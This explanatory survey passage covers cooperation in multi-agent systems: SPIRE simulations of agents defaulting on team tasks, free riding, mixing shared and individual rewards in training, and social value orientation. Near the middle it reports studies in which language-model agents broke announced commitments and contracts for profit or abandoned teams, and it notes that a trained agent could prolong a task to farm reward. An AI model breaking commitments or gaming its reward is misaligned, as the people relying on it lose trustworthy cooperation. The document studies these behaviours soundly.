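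Income and brownie points have different units, so the agent divides each by the larger of its values under the two choices. It then multiplies the brownie points result by a weight w and the income result by 1 − w, adds the two, and picks the choice with the higher total. Glass and Grosz call a higher w a higher level of *social consciousness*.

Suppose the agent with the offer of 12 has δ = 0.4, so it would leave if it considered only income. It expects its future income to be 40 a week if it stays and 36 if it leaves, and it has 20 brownie points.

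| | Stays | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Current income | 8 | 11 |
| Discounted future income | 26.7 | 24 |
| Total income, divided by the larger total | 0.990 | 1 |
| Brownie points afterwards | 21.5 | 14.7 |
| Brownie points, divided by the larger number | 1 | 0.682 |
| Overall value with w = 0.1 | 0.991 | 0.968 |

The agent now stays, as it would for any w above about 0.03. But if it had started with 200 points, losing five would hardly matter, and it would leave at w = 0.1 and stay only if w were above 0.22. A long record of reliability therefore makes it easier for an agent to default, so an agent with the same w may stay at one time and leave at another.

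Brownie points are easier to calculate than the weighted sums of Hogg and Jennings because an agent does not have to estimate its teammates' utilities. They are also less precise. The number of points does not depend on whether a teammate could take over the task, although this largely determines how much a default hurts the team.

### The best level of social consciousness

Glass and Grosz tested different values of the weight w with 12 agents, 400 tasks a week and 250 to 350 outside offers. They averaged 30 simulations of 52 weeks, leaving out the first ten weeks because the agents were still building up different records. The group's income from its own tasks rose steadily with w. Total income, which includes the outside offers, was highest at w = 0.3, although the results for neighbouring weights were too close to tell apart.

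Total income fell at higher weights because agents turned down offers worth more than the damage from dropping a task. With the group costs from 1999, an agent that drops a task worth 5 for an offer of 195 raises the total by about 61 even if nobody does the task, but an agent with a high enough w refuses the offer. This is unrelated to the finding that some weight on individual reward can help agents learn.

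The result also depends on how busy the team is. The peak at 0.3 appeared when ten of the 12 agents had a task in each time slot. With only two or six tasks per slot, total income appeared to be highest with no brownie points and varied little over a wide range of higher weights. A less busy team can easily find replacements, so defaults do less damage.

A designer who cares only about the joint goal should not aim for an intermediate level. The client who wants a house does not benefit from the carpenter's income from fences, so the relevant measure is income from team tasks. That income was highest when agents put all the weight on brownie points and never defaulted.

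### How the two policies compared

Grosz and colleagues ran both policies with 60 agents, 2,000 tasks a week and 600 outside offers, again over 52 weeks and 30 simulations. They first looked for the values of δ and w that gave the highest average individual income when all agents shared them.

| | Ranking-based policy | Discount-based policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best discount factor δ | 0.4 | 0.85 |
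| Best weight on brownie points | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group's income from tasks | Lower | Higher |
| Average individual income | Somewhat higher | Lower |
| Offers without a replacement, at 600 offers | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Offers without a replacement, at 1,500 offers | 47.8% | 5.6% |

Agents under the discount policy defaulted less because they lost income directly and could predict the loss well. Grosz and colleagues suspect that these better predictions also explain why brownie points did not help them. The team completed more of its work, but its members earned less because they lost part of their pay. Individual incomes are not quite comparable across policies, because only the discount policy included the reduction for the group's reputation.

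The policies differed most when offers were common. As the number of offers rose, agents accepted a smaller share of them under both policies, but the share fell much more sharply under the discount policy. Under the ranking policy, defaulting agents used up the available replacements, and average individual income fell once there were 1,000 offers or more, whereas it kept rising slightly under the discount policy. A team whose members get many outside offers therefore has a reason to prefer discounts, if it can reduce their pay.

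### Free riders in mixed teams

So far, all members of a team have weighed their choices in the same way. In a mixed team, less responsible agents may become *free riders*, which benefit from their teammates' reliability without being as reliable themselves.

In *Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents*, Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus (2000) tested this with 60 agents under the ranking policy. Some agents had δ = 0.95, so they weighted a weekly loss by a factor of 19 and almost never defaulted. The others had δ = 0.8 and weighted it by a factor of four. The agents with δ = 0.8 earned more, and their income rose further as the share of responsible teammates grew.

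They also defaulted more often as they became a smaller minority. Their defaults put them at the bottom of the ranking, where they received low-paying tasks. This made outside offers more attractive, and they lost fewer brownie points for defaulting on a low-paying task. A ranking can therefore create a cycle in which each punishment makes an unreliable agent more likely to default again.

When the teams instead mixed agents with and without brownie points, those without earned only slightly more. When outside offers came for just 10% of tasks, the agents with brownie points earned more. In a team where 11 out of 12 agents used brownie points, those agents earned 0.950 on a normalised scale and the other agent earned 0.935. This suggested that free riding might not raise an agent's earnings when outside offers are less common.

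Grosz and colleagues tested the idea with offers for 30% of tasks and found that it was wrong. The earlier test had used values of δ and w that suited a large number of offers. With fewer offers, the best values were different, and the responsible agents happened to be closer to them. When Grosz and colleagues gave the responsible agents the values that were best for a uniform team, slightly less responsible agents earned more in all three comparisons:

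- Under the ranking policy, agents with w = 0 earned more than agents with w = 0.1.
- Under the ranking policy, agents with δ = 0.3 earned more than agents with δ = 0.4.
- Under the discount policy, agents with δ = 0.75 earned more than agents with δ = 0.85.

The gains were small, and everyone's income rose with the share of responsible agents. A team made up entirely of less responsible agents earned less per member than a team of responsible ones. The agents therefore face something like a prisoner's dilemma.

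Grosz and colleagues conclude that designers have little incentive to build less responsible agents. They suggest aiming for an *epsilon-equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own choice. This is convincing for designers who would ignore a small gain, but an agent that maximises its income will take it. The three comparisons also cover only small deviations from the best values, so they do not show how much an agent could gain if its designer searched for the most profitable way to exploit the team.

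An agent can gain by defaulting because it receives the whole offer and pays only a sixtieth of the group cost. Charging it the full cost would remove this advantage. In the six-agent example, an agent charged the full cost of 6 would get 12 − 6 = 6 by leaving and 8 by staying, so it would stay. But it would also stay when a teammate could do the task and the default would raise the team's total. Grosz and colleagues expect that such a rule would practically end defaults and significantly reduce individual income. To find a better division of the cost, a designer would need information about future offers that may not be available.

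### Agents that learn when to default

The best δ and w depend on the team and the offers, and a designer may know neither in advance. *Learning and Decision-Making for Intention Reconciliation* (Das, Grosz and Pfeffer, 2002) therefore introduces a simpler version of SPIRE in which agents can learn when to default. Each default lowers the agent's pay and the whole group's, and both recover gradually.

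In this version, an agent that weighs its current gain against its later income needs only one number. It defaults when the offer exceeds the task by more than a cutoff of

β(1 − γ)δ / (1 − δ),

where β is how strongly a bad personal reputation lowers its pay and γ is the part of its reputation that carries over to the next step. With β = 0.5, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the cutoff is 2.25. An agent's past doesn't matter, since each further default reduces its later pay by the same amount. This avoids the spiral that the ranking caused.

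When all agents used the same cutoff, an intermediate one gave the highest average income, as in the earlier simulations. Free riding also occurred again in teams that mixed agents with cutoffs of 1 and 4.5. Agents with the lower cutoff earned more than the others in every mixture, and both types earned more when more of the team had the higher cutoff.

To learn a cutoff, an agent keeps two running estimates: its income over the next five steps after a default, and after staying. It defaults when an offer exceeds the task by more than the difference between them. Sometimes it does the opposite in order to keep exploring. Das and colleagues first put one learner in a team with nine agents that had a fixed cutoff. They compared its income with the best that an agent in its place could get with a fixed cutoff of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4:

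| Cutoff of the other nine | Best income with a fixed cutoff | Learner's income | Share of better-paid offers the learner took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.26 | 2.25 | 81% |
| 3 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 84% |

The learner did almost as well as possible, but by defaulting most of the time. When all ten agents learned, they took between 87% and 98% of the offers that paid better than their task, depending on how their learning rate was set. They earned 1.98 each, about what they would have earned by taking every such offer. Two agents learning together did better, with an income of 2.14, and defaulted on 69% of such offers.

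Das and colleagues attribute the poor result to differences between the ten agents' estimates, but the results for single learners suggest that free riding may be enough to explain it. If an agent profits most by defaulting often, whatever the other nine do, then ten agents that each learn what is most profitable will all default often. In a team of two, an agent's own defaults affect the group's reputation much more, so it has more reason to default less often.

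Das and colleagues suggest replacing individual reputations with a fee of about 2 for every default, which would make all agents behave roughly as if they had the best cutoff. But in experiments by Teague and Sonenberg, which Grosz and colleagues describe, penalties for leaving generally worsened the group's results because agents that expected better offers avoided joint tasks.

In these studies the designers set the rule for earning a good reputation, and the agents at most learned how to respond to it. In more recent systems, the agents also learn the rule. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents assign reputations to their neighbours, and these reputations change the rewards from which the neighbours learn. This discouraged free riding, but when the reward for defecting was too high, agents could no longer tell who was cooperating,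 and cooperation collapsed. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) presents COOPER, an algorithm that lets agents learn both how to assign reputations and how to act on them, without a central authority. So learning agents can overcome the failure of 2002 if they also learn to influence each other, at least while the temptation to defect is moderate.

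### How far the results apply to other teams

The best settings from SPIRE do not carry over to other teams, because the best weight on brownie points was 0.3, 0.1 or 0 depending on the policy, the number of offers and how busy the team was. When agents keep the gain from defaulting and their team shares the loss, they default too often unless something restrains them, and a less responsible agent can benefit from responsible teammates. This general pattern is more reliable than the settings because it also appeared in the simplified model of Das and colleagues. But the same research group built all these models, and it chose offers that were often worth more than the damage from accepting them.

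Defaults did less harm in the SPIRE experiments than they would on a building site, because every agent could do every task and no task had to wait for another. If a carpenter abandons a staircase, the mason may not be able to finish it, and the electrician may not be able to start work upstairs. A team like this should use stricter penalties than the simulations suggest.

The policies also work only on agents that want something the team can give or withhold. Agents in SPIRE want money, which the team pays them. If the carpenter leaves because it hates carrying bricks, lower pay may not make it stay. The crew could adapt the ranking policy by letting the most reliable members choose their tasks first, but the SPIRE experiments did not test this.

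Agents built on language models are less predictable than agents that follow a formula. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models broke publicly announced commitments in about 56.6% of scenarios in one-round games. These games resemble the last week in SPIRE, because a broken promise has no later consequences in either. Repeated dealings do not reliably solve the problem. In ten-round games, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. Models also differed in whether they treated announcements as binding, which gave some a lasting advantage.

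In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol played suppliers and made more profit than a reference agent by breaking contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games. The models did not comply more often when the contracts were easier to fulfil, so a team cannot rely on agents to keep their commitments just because those commitments are feasible.

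Finally, an agent in SPIRE cannot leave its team. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), 24–80% of language-model agents that had not been mistreated left when they had a standing invitation from another team, compared with 1–7% without an invitation. Both social-commitment policies rely on later income within the team, so they do little to restrain an agent that can default and then start with a clean record on another team.

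## Training agents on a mixture of shared and individual reward

The agents in SPIRE already know how to do their tasks and only decide whether to do them. When agents still have to learn a task, the weight on individual reward also affects how fast they learn and which policies they find. A preference that would lead a skilled agent away from the joint goal may therefore help an agent that is still learning. This may explain why, in 2020 experiments by Durugkar and colleagues, some teams did better at the joint goal when their members gave weight to their own preferences.

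### How a preference becomes a reward

The researchers gave each agent a preferred policy and inferred from it the individual reward Rₖ in the agent's mixed reward, αRₑ + (1 − α)Rₖ. Liebman (2019), in *Sequential Decision Making in Artificial Musical Intelligence*, gives a fuller account of the experiments and describes the steps:

1. A program runs the preferred policy and records each state together with the action that the policy chose there.
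2. The agent learns to imitate this record by adjusting its own policy until the recorded actions become likely. This is *behavioural cloning*. After 2,000 rounds, the agents gave the recorded action an average probability of about 0.6 in one task and 0.82 in the other.
3. A second neural network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the recorded actions from the agent's own. Its output D is the estimated probability that an action comes from the record.
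4. The agent's individual reward for an action is Rₖ = −log(1 − D).

The reward rises from 0.11 when D is 0.1 to 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.3 when D is 0.9, so the agent gets more reward by acting like the preferred policy. This method is called *generative adversarial imitation learning*. Behavioural cloning alone usually produces a poor policy, because a small mistake can take the agent into a state that the record does not cover, where it makes further mistakes. An agent trained with a reward can learn to recover from these mistakes.

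After this pretraining, the agents start on the joint task. Each agent updates its own policy with *proximal policy optimization*, a standard algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. Small steps help in a team because every agent has to adapt to teammates that are also changing.

### Predators and chords

In the first task, four predators chase one randomly moving prey on a 10 × 10 grid whose opposite edges are connected. They catch it by occupying all four squares around it. A capture ends the run and gives every predator a reward of 1. If the prey is still free after 100 steps, every predator gets −1. All other steps give a shared reward of 0. The score is the number of steps to capture, so lower is better.

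There were four possible preferences for a predator:

- move at random;
- take the shortest way to the prey (*greedy*);
- go to an assigned square next to the prey, so that the four predators surround it;
- tighten a circle around the prey, sometimes by choosing a more distant square to avoid blocking another predator.

The second task is musical. Each of four agents plays one of 12 notes at every step, and together they should produce a sequence of varied seventh chords. The shared reward has three parts, each of which is 1 or 0: whether the notes form a valid chord, whether the notes differ from the previous ones, and whether the intervals between the notes differ. With weights w₁ and w₂, the reward is

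w₂ × (valid chord) + (1 − w₂) × [w₁ × (new notes) + (1 − w₁) × (new intervals)].

If w₂ is 0.8, repeating a valid chord exactly is worth 0.8, and a new but invalid combination is worth 0.2. If w₂ is 0.2, the values are swapped. Each of the four preferences combined one of two weight settings with a liking for either major or minor chords.

With four agents and four preferences, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign a preference to each agent, and Durugkar and colleagues tested 23 of them. Ignoring which agent has which preference, there are only 35 distinct teams. The 23 include every team with one, two or four different preferences and leave out the 12 teams with exactly three. But which agent has which preference matters when agents have different mixing factors, and the researchers tried only one arrangement of each team.

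Liebman lists 16 mixing schemes for these teams. Some give all four agents the same α (0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1), and others give one or two agents a different α from the rest, as in (1, 1, 1, 0.5). With eight runs for each combination, the chord task alone required 2,944 training runs.

### What the agents learned

In the chord task, individual reward mainly made learning faster. After 500 steps, teams in which every agent had α = 0.9 did much better than fully selfless teams (α = 1) for almost all combinations of preferences. After 29,500 steps, near the end of training, α = 0.9 did about as well as α = 1 or better, and no other single scheme did better across the teams. Teams that ignored the shared reward (α = 0) hardly improved.

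One agent with preferences could be enough. In an earlier comparison, a team with α values of (1, 1, 1, 0.5) did better than teams where every agent had 0.5 or every agent had 1. Liebman also measured how well agents satisfied the preferences behind the recorded examples. Agents with α = 0 did best, as expected, but even a team with one fully selfish member (1, 1, 1, 0) consistently scored higher on this measure than a selfless team.

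Teams whose agents had the same preference did better at first because teammates behaved similarly. The other teams caught up later.

In the predator-prey task, the best weights on the shared reward were much lower. After 99,000 steps, teams with α = 0.1 or 0.5 did best for many combinations of preferences.

Durugkar and colleagues mark the best of the 16 schemes for each team and note that it is generally not the selfless one. That alone is weak evidence, because if all 16 schemes were equally good and only luck separated them, the selfless scheme would still come first for only about one team in 16. The stronger evidence is that the same few schemes did well for many different teams.

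### Searching for a mixing scheme

An agent's α can be any number from 0 to 1, so a few fixed schemes may miss the best one. Testing just five values for each of four agents would take 5⁴ = 625 training runs. Durugkar and colleagues instead used *Bayesian optimization*, a method for finding good settings when each test is expensive:

1. Train a team with each of a few mixing schemes and record the scores.
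2. Fit a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, that predicts the score of every other scheme and how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Test the scheme that looks most worthwhile, either because the model predicts a high score or because it is very uncertain.
4. Add the result to the data, fit the model again and repeat.

| | Predator-prey | Chords |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 34 | 29 |
| Best mixing scheme | (0.15, 0.09, 0.19, 0.35) | (0.98, 0.69, 0.95, 0.49) |
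| Result | Capture in 17.68 steps on average | More than three times the result of the selfless scheme |

The predators' result is more than twice as good as that of the baseline Durugkar and colleagues call their strongest. That baseline may be a scripted policy rather than a selfless learning team, because they also use the preferred policies as baselines, and the surround policy takes 38.97 steps in one of Liebman's lists. They say the predators also beat the selfless scheme, but don't say by how much in the text.

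The search also favours lucky results. If two schemes are equally good and one gets an unusually good training run, the search will rank that one higher and test more schemes near it. The winning scheme therefore needs new training runs before anyone can tell how good it is.

A predator receives an imitation reward at every step but a shared reward only once, so the predators' low weights do not mean that they were nearly indifferent to the joint goal. The search does show that the four agents in the chord task did best with quite different weights, which a single α for the team could not have provided.

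### Why individual reward helped

The result surprised Durugkar and colleagues. Their equilibrium condition shows when individual preferences do not prevent the best outcome, so in theory the preferences are harmless at best. The researchers leave explaining the gap between theory and experiment to future work.

By that condition, the predators should have failed. The imitation reward is positive at every step and catching the prey ends the run, so a predator that helps catch it at step 18 loses the imitation rewards of the next 82 steps. At 0.69 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, those rewards are worth about 32 at the start of the run, while letting the prey escape lowers the discounted shared reward by only 1.2. The threshold for α would be 32/(32 + 1.2) ≈ 0.96, far above the best weights of 0.09 to 0.35.

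The calculation assumes that a predator can avoid the capture and still resemble its preferred policy about half the time. But a greedy predator prefers to walk straight to the prey, so it would have to go against its preference in order to let the prey escape. Three of the four preferred policies can catch the prey without any learning. These preferences are partly instructions for the task, so a team that follows them receives help that the selfless team may not have had.

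The chord preferences similarly help agents learn the joint task. The program that produced the recorded sequences repeatedly drew 20 valid chords and picked the one that best fitted the preference. Every example was therefore a valid chord, so an agent that imitated the examples practised its part in a correct solution.

The shared reward also gives the predators little to learn from. An untrained predator gets −1 in almost every run, whether it was one step from a capture or far from the prey. The imitation reward arrives at every step and distinguishes good moves from bad ones. Liebman considers this a large part of the explanation, along with preferences guiding the agents towards a smaller and more promising set of policies.

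This explanation fits the chord task less well. Any agent may play any note of a chord, so the 48 valid chords give 48 × 24 = 1,152 valid combinations of notes out of 20,736, or one in 18. The figure in both accounts is one in 432, which includes each chord only once. The agents also get some reward for changing notes. This may be why the chord agents did best with more weight on the shared reward than the predators did.

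Pretraining could explain part of the gain too. In the chord experiments Liebman describes, the selfless agents had the same pretraining as the others, so a difference between α = 0.9 and α = 1 must come from the reward. In the predator experiments, preferences for useful policies improved early results under every mixing scheme. At α = 1, a preference can affect results only through imitation during pretraining, so even the selfless teams got a head start from it. But Durugkar and colleagues describe the selfless team in their search as having "no previous preferences". If that team also had no pretraining, the search compares teams that differ in both reward and pretraining.

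A further possibility is that preferences help only by making teammates predictable, which leaves each agent with fewer policies to consider. Durugkar and colleagues report that a control experiment in their appendix ruled out a smaller search space as the cause. Liebman tested the idea by freezing the policies of one, two or three agents in the chord task while the others continued to learn:

- When the frozen agents had learned with α = 0, the team did worse, and with four identical preferences it got worse with each agent frozen.
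- When the frozen agents had learned with α = 1 and all had the same preference, freezing one agent improved the result. Freezing two or three made learning faster but not better in the end.
- When the frozen agents had learned with α = 1 and had different preferences, freezing three sped up learning, but no number of frozen agents improved the final result.

Predictable teammates sometimes help, but not reliably enough to explain the gains. However, testing this with frozen agents is somewhat unfair because they can't adapt to their teammates, while an agent with a preference can be fairly predictable and still adapt.

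### Why even a random preference helped

An intermediate mixing scheme gave better results than α = 1 even for predators that preferred to move at random. This is harder to explain, because their preference contains no information about the task and teams with this preference did worse overall.

The likely reason is that some randomness is useful in this task. Predators that all rush towards the prey get in each other's way and tend to approach from the same side. In one of Liebman's lists, scripted greedy predators took 86.28 steps on average. When they moved at random 30% of the time, they took 45.94, because the random moves spread them out. An individual reward for acting at random may similarly stop learning agents from settling too early on a poor way of hunting.

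This evidence is weak because Liebman gives two conflicting lists of scores for the scripted predators. The surround policy takes 38.97 steps in one and 98.13 in the other. Still, many learning algorithms can reward randomness directly, without any preferences. A designer who sees a gain from a random preference should try rewarding randomness directly first.

### Credit assignment

A selfless agent also has to work out how much it contributed to a shared reward, which researchers call *credit assignment*. When credit assignment fails, the team may have a *lazy agent* problem, in which an agent that contributes little still receives high rewards because its teammates do well, so it has little reason to improve. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) describes this problem.

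The problem gets harder as the team grows. Suppose n builders each decide at random whether to work or idle, and each one who works adds 3 to the day's shared reward. A builder can estimate its own effect by comparing the average reward on days it worked with the average on days it idled, but the other builders' choices add noise to both averages. The builder needs 9(n − 1) days to estimate its effect of 3 with a standard error of 1. That is 9 days in a team of two, 81 in a team of ten and 891 in a team of 100.

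Now suppose the ten builders have α = 0.5 and each gets an individual reward of 3 for working. Working still raises a builder's mixed reward by 3, but its teammates cause half as much variation in that reward, so the builder needs about 20 days instead of 81 for the same precision.

If working instead lowers the individual reward by 2, it raises the mixed reward by only 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. Working is still the better choice, but the builder needs 729 days to estimate this small effect with the same relative precision. The best outcome is an equilibrium in both cases, but an individual reward can speed up learning considerably if it favors actions that serve the joint goal, and slow it down even more if it discourages them.

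A designer can also solve credit assignment without individual preferences. *Counterfactual* methods compare the value of the team's actions with the average value if one agent had acted differently while the others' actions stayed the same. A builder who works gets a credit of 1.5, and one who idles gets −1.5, whatever the other nine do. This requires a model that estimates the team's value for actions nobody took. Other methods learn to split the team's value into a part for each agent.

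### Raising the weight on the team during training

If individual reward is useful mainly at the beginning, a designer can reduce it as the agents improve. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2. A parameter called *team spirit*, written τ, determined how much of their rewards the agents shared:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the reward that agent i earned itself and ρ̄ is the team's average. Suppose one agent in a team of five earns 5 and the others earn nothing, so the average is 1. With τ = 0.3, the successful agent receives 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 and each of the others receives 0.3, for a total of 5. With τ = 1, all five receive 1, which also totals 5.

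OpenAI first trained the agents with a low τ, while each was learning basic skills and needed to know which of its own actions had worked. It then raised τ so that they would learn to act for the team. Unlike the mixing factor, team spirit shares the agents' own rewards instead of using a separate joint goal. A crew could use the same schedule with α, for example by raising it from 0.5 to 1.

OpenAI also tried a variant without a schedule, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The developers drew τ at random from four values for each game and let the agents observe it. After a short period of training, they decided it was not helping and turned it off. This quick judgement during development is little evidence about whether agents can learn to play well at several levels of team spirit.

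A schedule trains a single policy first on individual reward and then on the team's. *Individual-reward-assisted learning*, a method from 2022, instead trains two policies for each agent, one on its individual reward and one on the shared reward. A constraint on how far the two may differ lets each guide the other. In the end the agent acts on the shared-reward policy, so a misleading individual reward should do less harm than it would if the two rewards were combined into one.

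### Adjusting the update instead of the reward

A learning algorithm turns rewards into a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the agent's parameters changes its result fastest. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024), combine individual and collective interests at this point. Their method is *altruistic gradient adjustment*, or AgA. The agents minimise losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and change their parameters in the direction opposite to

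ξc + λ(ξ + Hcᵀξc).

Here ξc is the gradient of the collective loss, which is the sum of all the agents' losses. The vector ξ contains the gradient of each agent's own loss, and Hc describes the curvature of the collective loss, or how quickly ξc changes. The number λ sets the size of the adjustment and is unrelated to the weight on teammates' rewards.

For a single parameter, where the collective loss has curvature h, the formula becomes (1 + λh)ξc + λξ. This mixes the collective and individual gradients with a mixing factor of (1 + λh)/(1 + λh + λ). With λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.91 where the collective loss has no curvature and 0.97 where h is 20. AgA therefore gives the collective loss more weight where it curves sharply upwards, as it may near an optimum.

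The algorithm also chooses the sign of λ. Li and colleagues prove that with the right sign, the adjustment turns the update towards stable optima of the collective loss and away from unstable points. In a small example, choosing the sign this way reduced the number of steps by about 15%. In the one-parameter case, near a stable optimum, λ becomes negative when the agent's own interest opposes the collective one strongly enough. The update then moves the agent against its own interest, so AgA does not guarantee an agent anything.

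They tested the method in a public goods game with two players, who each have 1 unit to contribute to a pot that grows by half. If nobody contributes, they have 2 units in total, and if both contribute everything, they have 3. The averages over 50 runs were:

| What the players follow | Total for both players | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Their own losses | 2.316 | 32% |
| Their own payoff plus weighted social welfare | 2.684 | 68% |
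| The collective loss | 2.814 | 81% |
| AgA | 2.903 | 90% |

In this game every extra contribution raises the total, so players that follow the collective loss have no reason to contribute less than 3. Their shortfall must come from the learning process rather than a conflict of interests. AgA reaches a higher total and divides it slightly more equally, with an equality score of 0.960 compared with 0.941.

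Li and colleagues also report better collective results than other methods in two games about shared resources and in a battle from the video game StarCraft II, where 10 units fight 11 enemies. In the battle, each unit earns reward for the damage it does and loses reward for dying, so it may prefer to let others take the risks. For a crew that has to finish a house, the collective loss would need to include finishing the house.

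### Preferences that the team learns

In the 2020 experiments, the agents were given preferences and the researchers looked for suitable weights. In two methods from 2026, the agents instead learn preferences that are useful to the team. Both methods apply when the whole team receives the same list of results, such as the cost, construction speed and quality of a house.

Xia and Herrmann distinguish two levels. The *team preference* is a fixed list of weights from outside, for example 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for quality, and it alone determines how good the team's result is. Each agent also has *individual preferences*, which are its own weights on the same parts. They influence how it learns but do not change the evaluation of the team. The method repeats four steps:

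1. A counterfactual calculation estimates each agent's contribution to every part of the goal separately. The carpenter might get a credit of −1 for speed and +3 for quality.
2. The agent combines these credits using its individual weights and updates its policy. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5 the carpenter's action is worth 1, and with 0.2 and 0.8 it is worth 2.2.
3. The algorithm evaluates how the updated policies affect the team's result under the fixed team preference.
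4. It shifts each agent's individual weights in the direction that would have made the policy update more useful to the team.

The last step uses a *meta-gradient*, a gradient that passes through the learning step itself. If more weight on quality would have led the carpenter to a policy that helps the crew more, the meta-gradient raises that weight. The carpenter may then specialise in careful work and the mason in speed, even though the client values both equally.

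Xia and Herrmann tested one version with static learned weights and one whose weights depend on the current situation. In a standard set of simulated coordination tasks, both versions found better trade-offs between the parts of the goal than the comparison methods did, and the situation-dependent version did best.

In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also have agents learn different preferences that complement each other. They prove that under suitable conditions, giving the agents different preferences leads to a *first-order* improvement in the team's objective, meaning that for small differences, the gain is roughly proportional to the size of the difference. In one of their experiments, a traffic-control task, the method improved both performance and coordination.

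The proof partly fills the gap left by Durugkar and colleagues, because it shows that preferences can improve a team's result rather than just preserve it. But it applies to preferences chosen for the team's benefit. The carpenter hated carrying bricks before taking the job, and nothing in the theory suggests that this preference will complement the mason's. Learned preferences are also only a means to a better result, so nobody has to satisfy them. A designer who has obligations to the agents or their users should keep the preferences they actually have separate from weights that the algorithm may change.

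Neither method alone solves the problem of sparse rewards. In a doctoral project, Thakar argues that research typically treats coordination, conflicting objectives and sparse feedback separately, and is developing a framework for all three.

### How to choose a mixing scheme

The experiments suggest a procedure for a designer who knows the agents' preferences and can afford several training runs:

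1. Put the shared and individual rewards on fixed scales, using totals over a whole run and not the rewards for a single step.
2. Train a selfless team (α = 1) several times, with the same pretraining and the same amount of training that the other teams will get.
3. Give all agents the same α and try a few values, such as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The best region was near 0.9 for chords and between 0.1 and 0.5 for predators, so no value is a safe default.
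4. Search for unequal schemes with Bayesian optimization, starting from the best common value. Give the selfless team a similar number of runs to tune its own settings, such as the learning rate.
5. Train the best scheme and the selfless team again from new random starting points, and compare only these runs.
6. Measure the joint goal and the agents' preference scores separately, including the score of the worst-off agent. A scheme may improve the task while one agent gets nothing it wants.
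7. Continue training with α rising to 1. If the task result stays good, the individual rewards were only needed for learning, and the designer can decide whether to keep them for the agents' sake.

The last step matters because a scheme that helps an agent learn may cause problems once the agent is skilled. A skilled agent with a low α could still find the profitable deviation it missed as a beginner, such as prolonging the hunt to collect more imitation reward.

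If a mixture beats the selfless team, the designer may also want to know whether the preferences themselves are responsible. Each of the following controls tests a different explanation:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Selfless team that imitates the same examples first | Pretraining gave a head start |
| Selfless team with extra reward for progress, such as moving closer to the prey | The agents needed more frequent feedback |
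| Selfless team with counterfactual credit | The agents could not tell what they had contributed |
| Selfless team with a reward for varied actions | The agents needed more exploration |
| Preferences whose examples do not solve any of the task | The preferences contained instructions |
| The same preferences, exchanged among the agents | It matters which agent has which preference |

For example, suppose a selfless team without pretraining needs 70 steps to catch the prey, and a pretrained team with preferences needs 20. If the selfless team needs 45 steps after the same pretraining, and 22 when it also gets a reward for approaching the prey, then only 2 steps of the original 50-step difference can be attributed to the preferences. A designer with these (invented) results could drop the preferences and the team would catch the prey almost as quickly, but the designer would have to keep them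 if the team is also meant to give its members what they want.

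## Giving members of one team different degrees of concern for others

The best mixing scheme for the chord task gave the four agents quite different weights on the joint goal. Members of a team can also differ in how much they care about each other's rewards. The weight λ expresses this concern as a number from 0 to 1. *Social value orientation*, a concept from social psychology, expresses it as an angle that represents how an agent aims to divide reward between itself and others.

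### How an angle becomes a reward

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, first calculate the *reward angle*, which describes the division that an agent actually observes:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent also has a *target angle*. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, one with 45° is prosocial, and one with 90° is altruistic. The agent maximises its own reward minus a penalty for missing the target:

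own reward − w × |target angle − θ|

The weight w sets the size of the penalty for a miss. The angle uses rewards averaged over recent steps, because in any single step most agents earn nothing.

Suppose an agent with a target of 60° picks apples alongside four others, and each apple is worth 1. It can pick for itself all the time, or spend part of its time helping the others to pick more. With w = 0.2 and angles in radians, its options are:

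| | Own reward per step | Others' average | Reward angle | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only picks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 26.6° | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Helps | 0.1 | 0.2 | 63.4° | 0.012 | 0.088 |

The agent slightly prefers to help. If every apple were worth 10, the angles and penalties would stay the same, but the values would be 1.88 and 0.99, and the agent would pick apples for itself. The weight w therefore has to fit the scale of the rewards, as a mixing factor does.

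An agent with a target angle wants a certain division between itself and the others, which is different from wanting the others to do well. With a target of 45°, the agent in the example would miss by 18.4° in both rows, so it would dislike being behind the others as much as being ahead.

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler formula without a penalty. The agent maximises its own reward times cos θ plus the others' average reward times sin θ, where θ is now the target angle. At 45° the two weights are equal, as with λ = 0.5. At 30° they are 0.87 and 0.5, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.37. An agent with a positive angle always welcomes a gain for the others. The paper also uses negative angles, such as −15°, which make an agent dislike such gains.

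### Mixed and uniform populations

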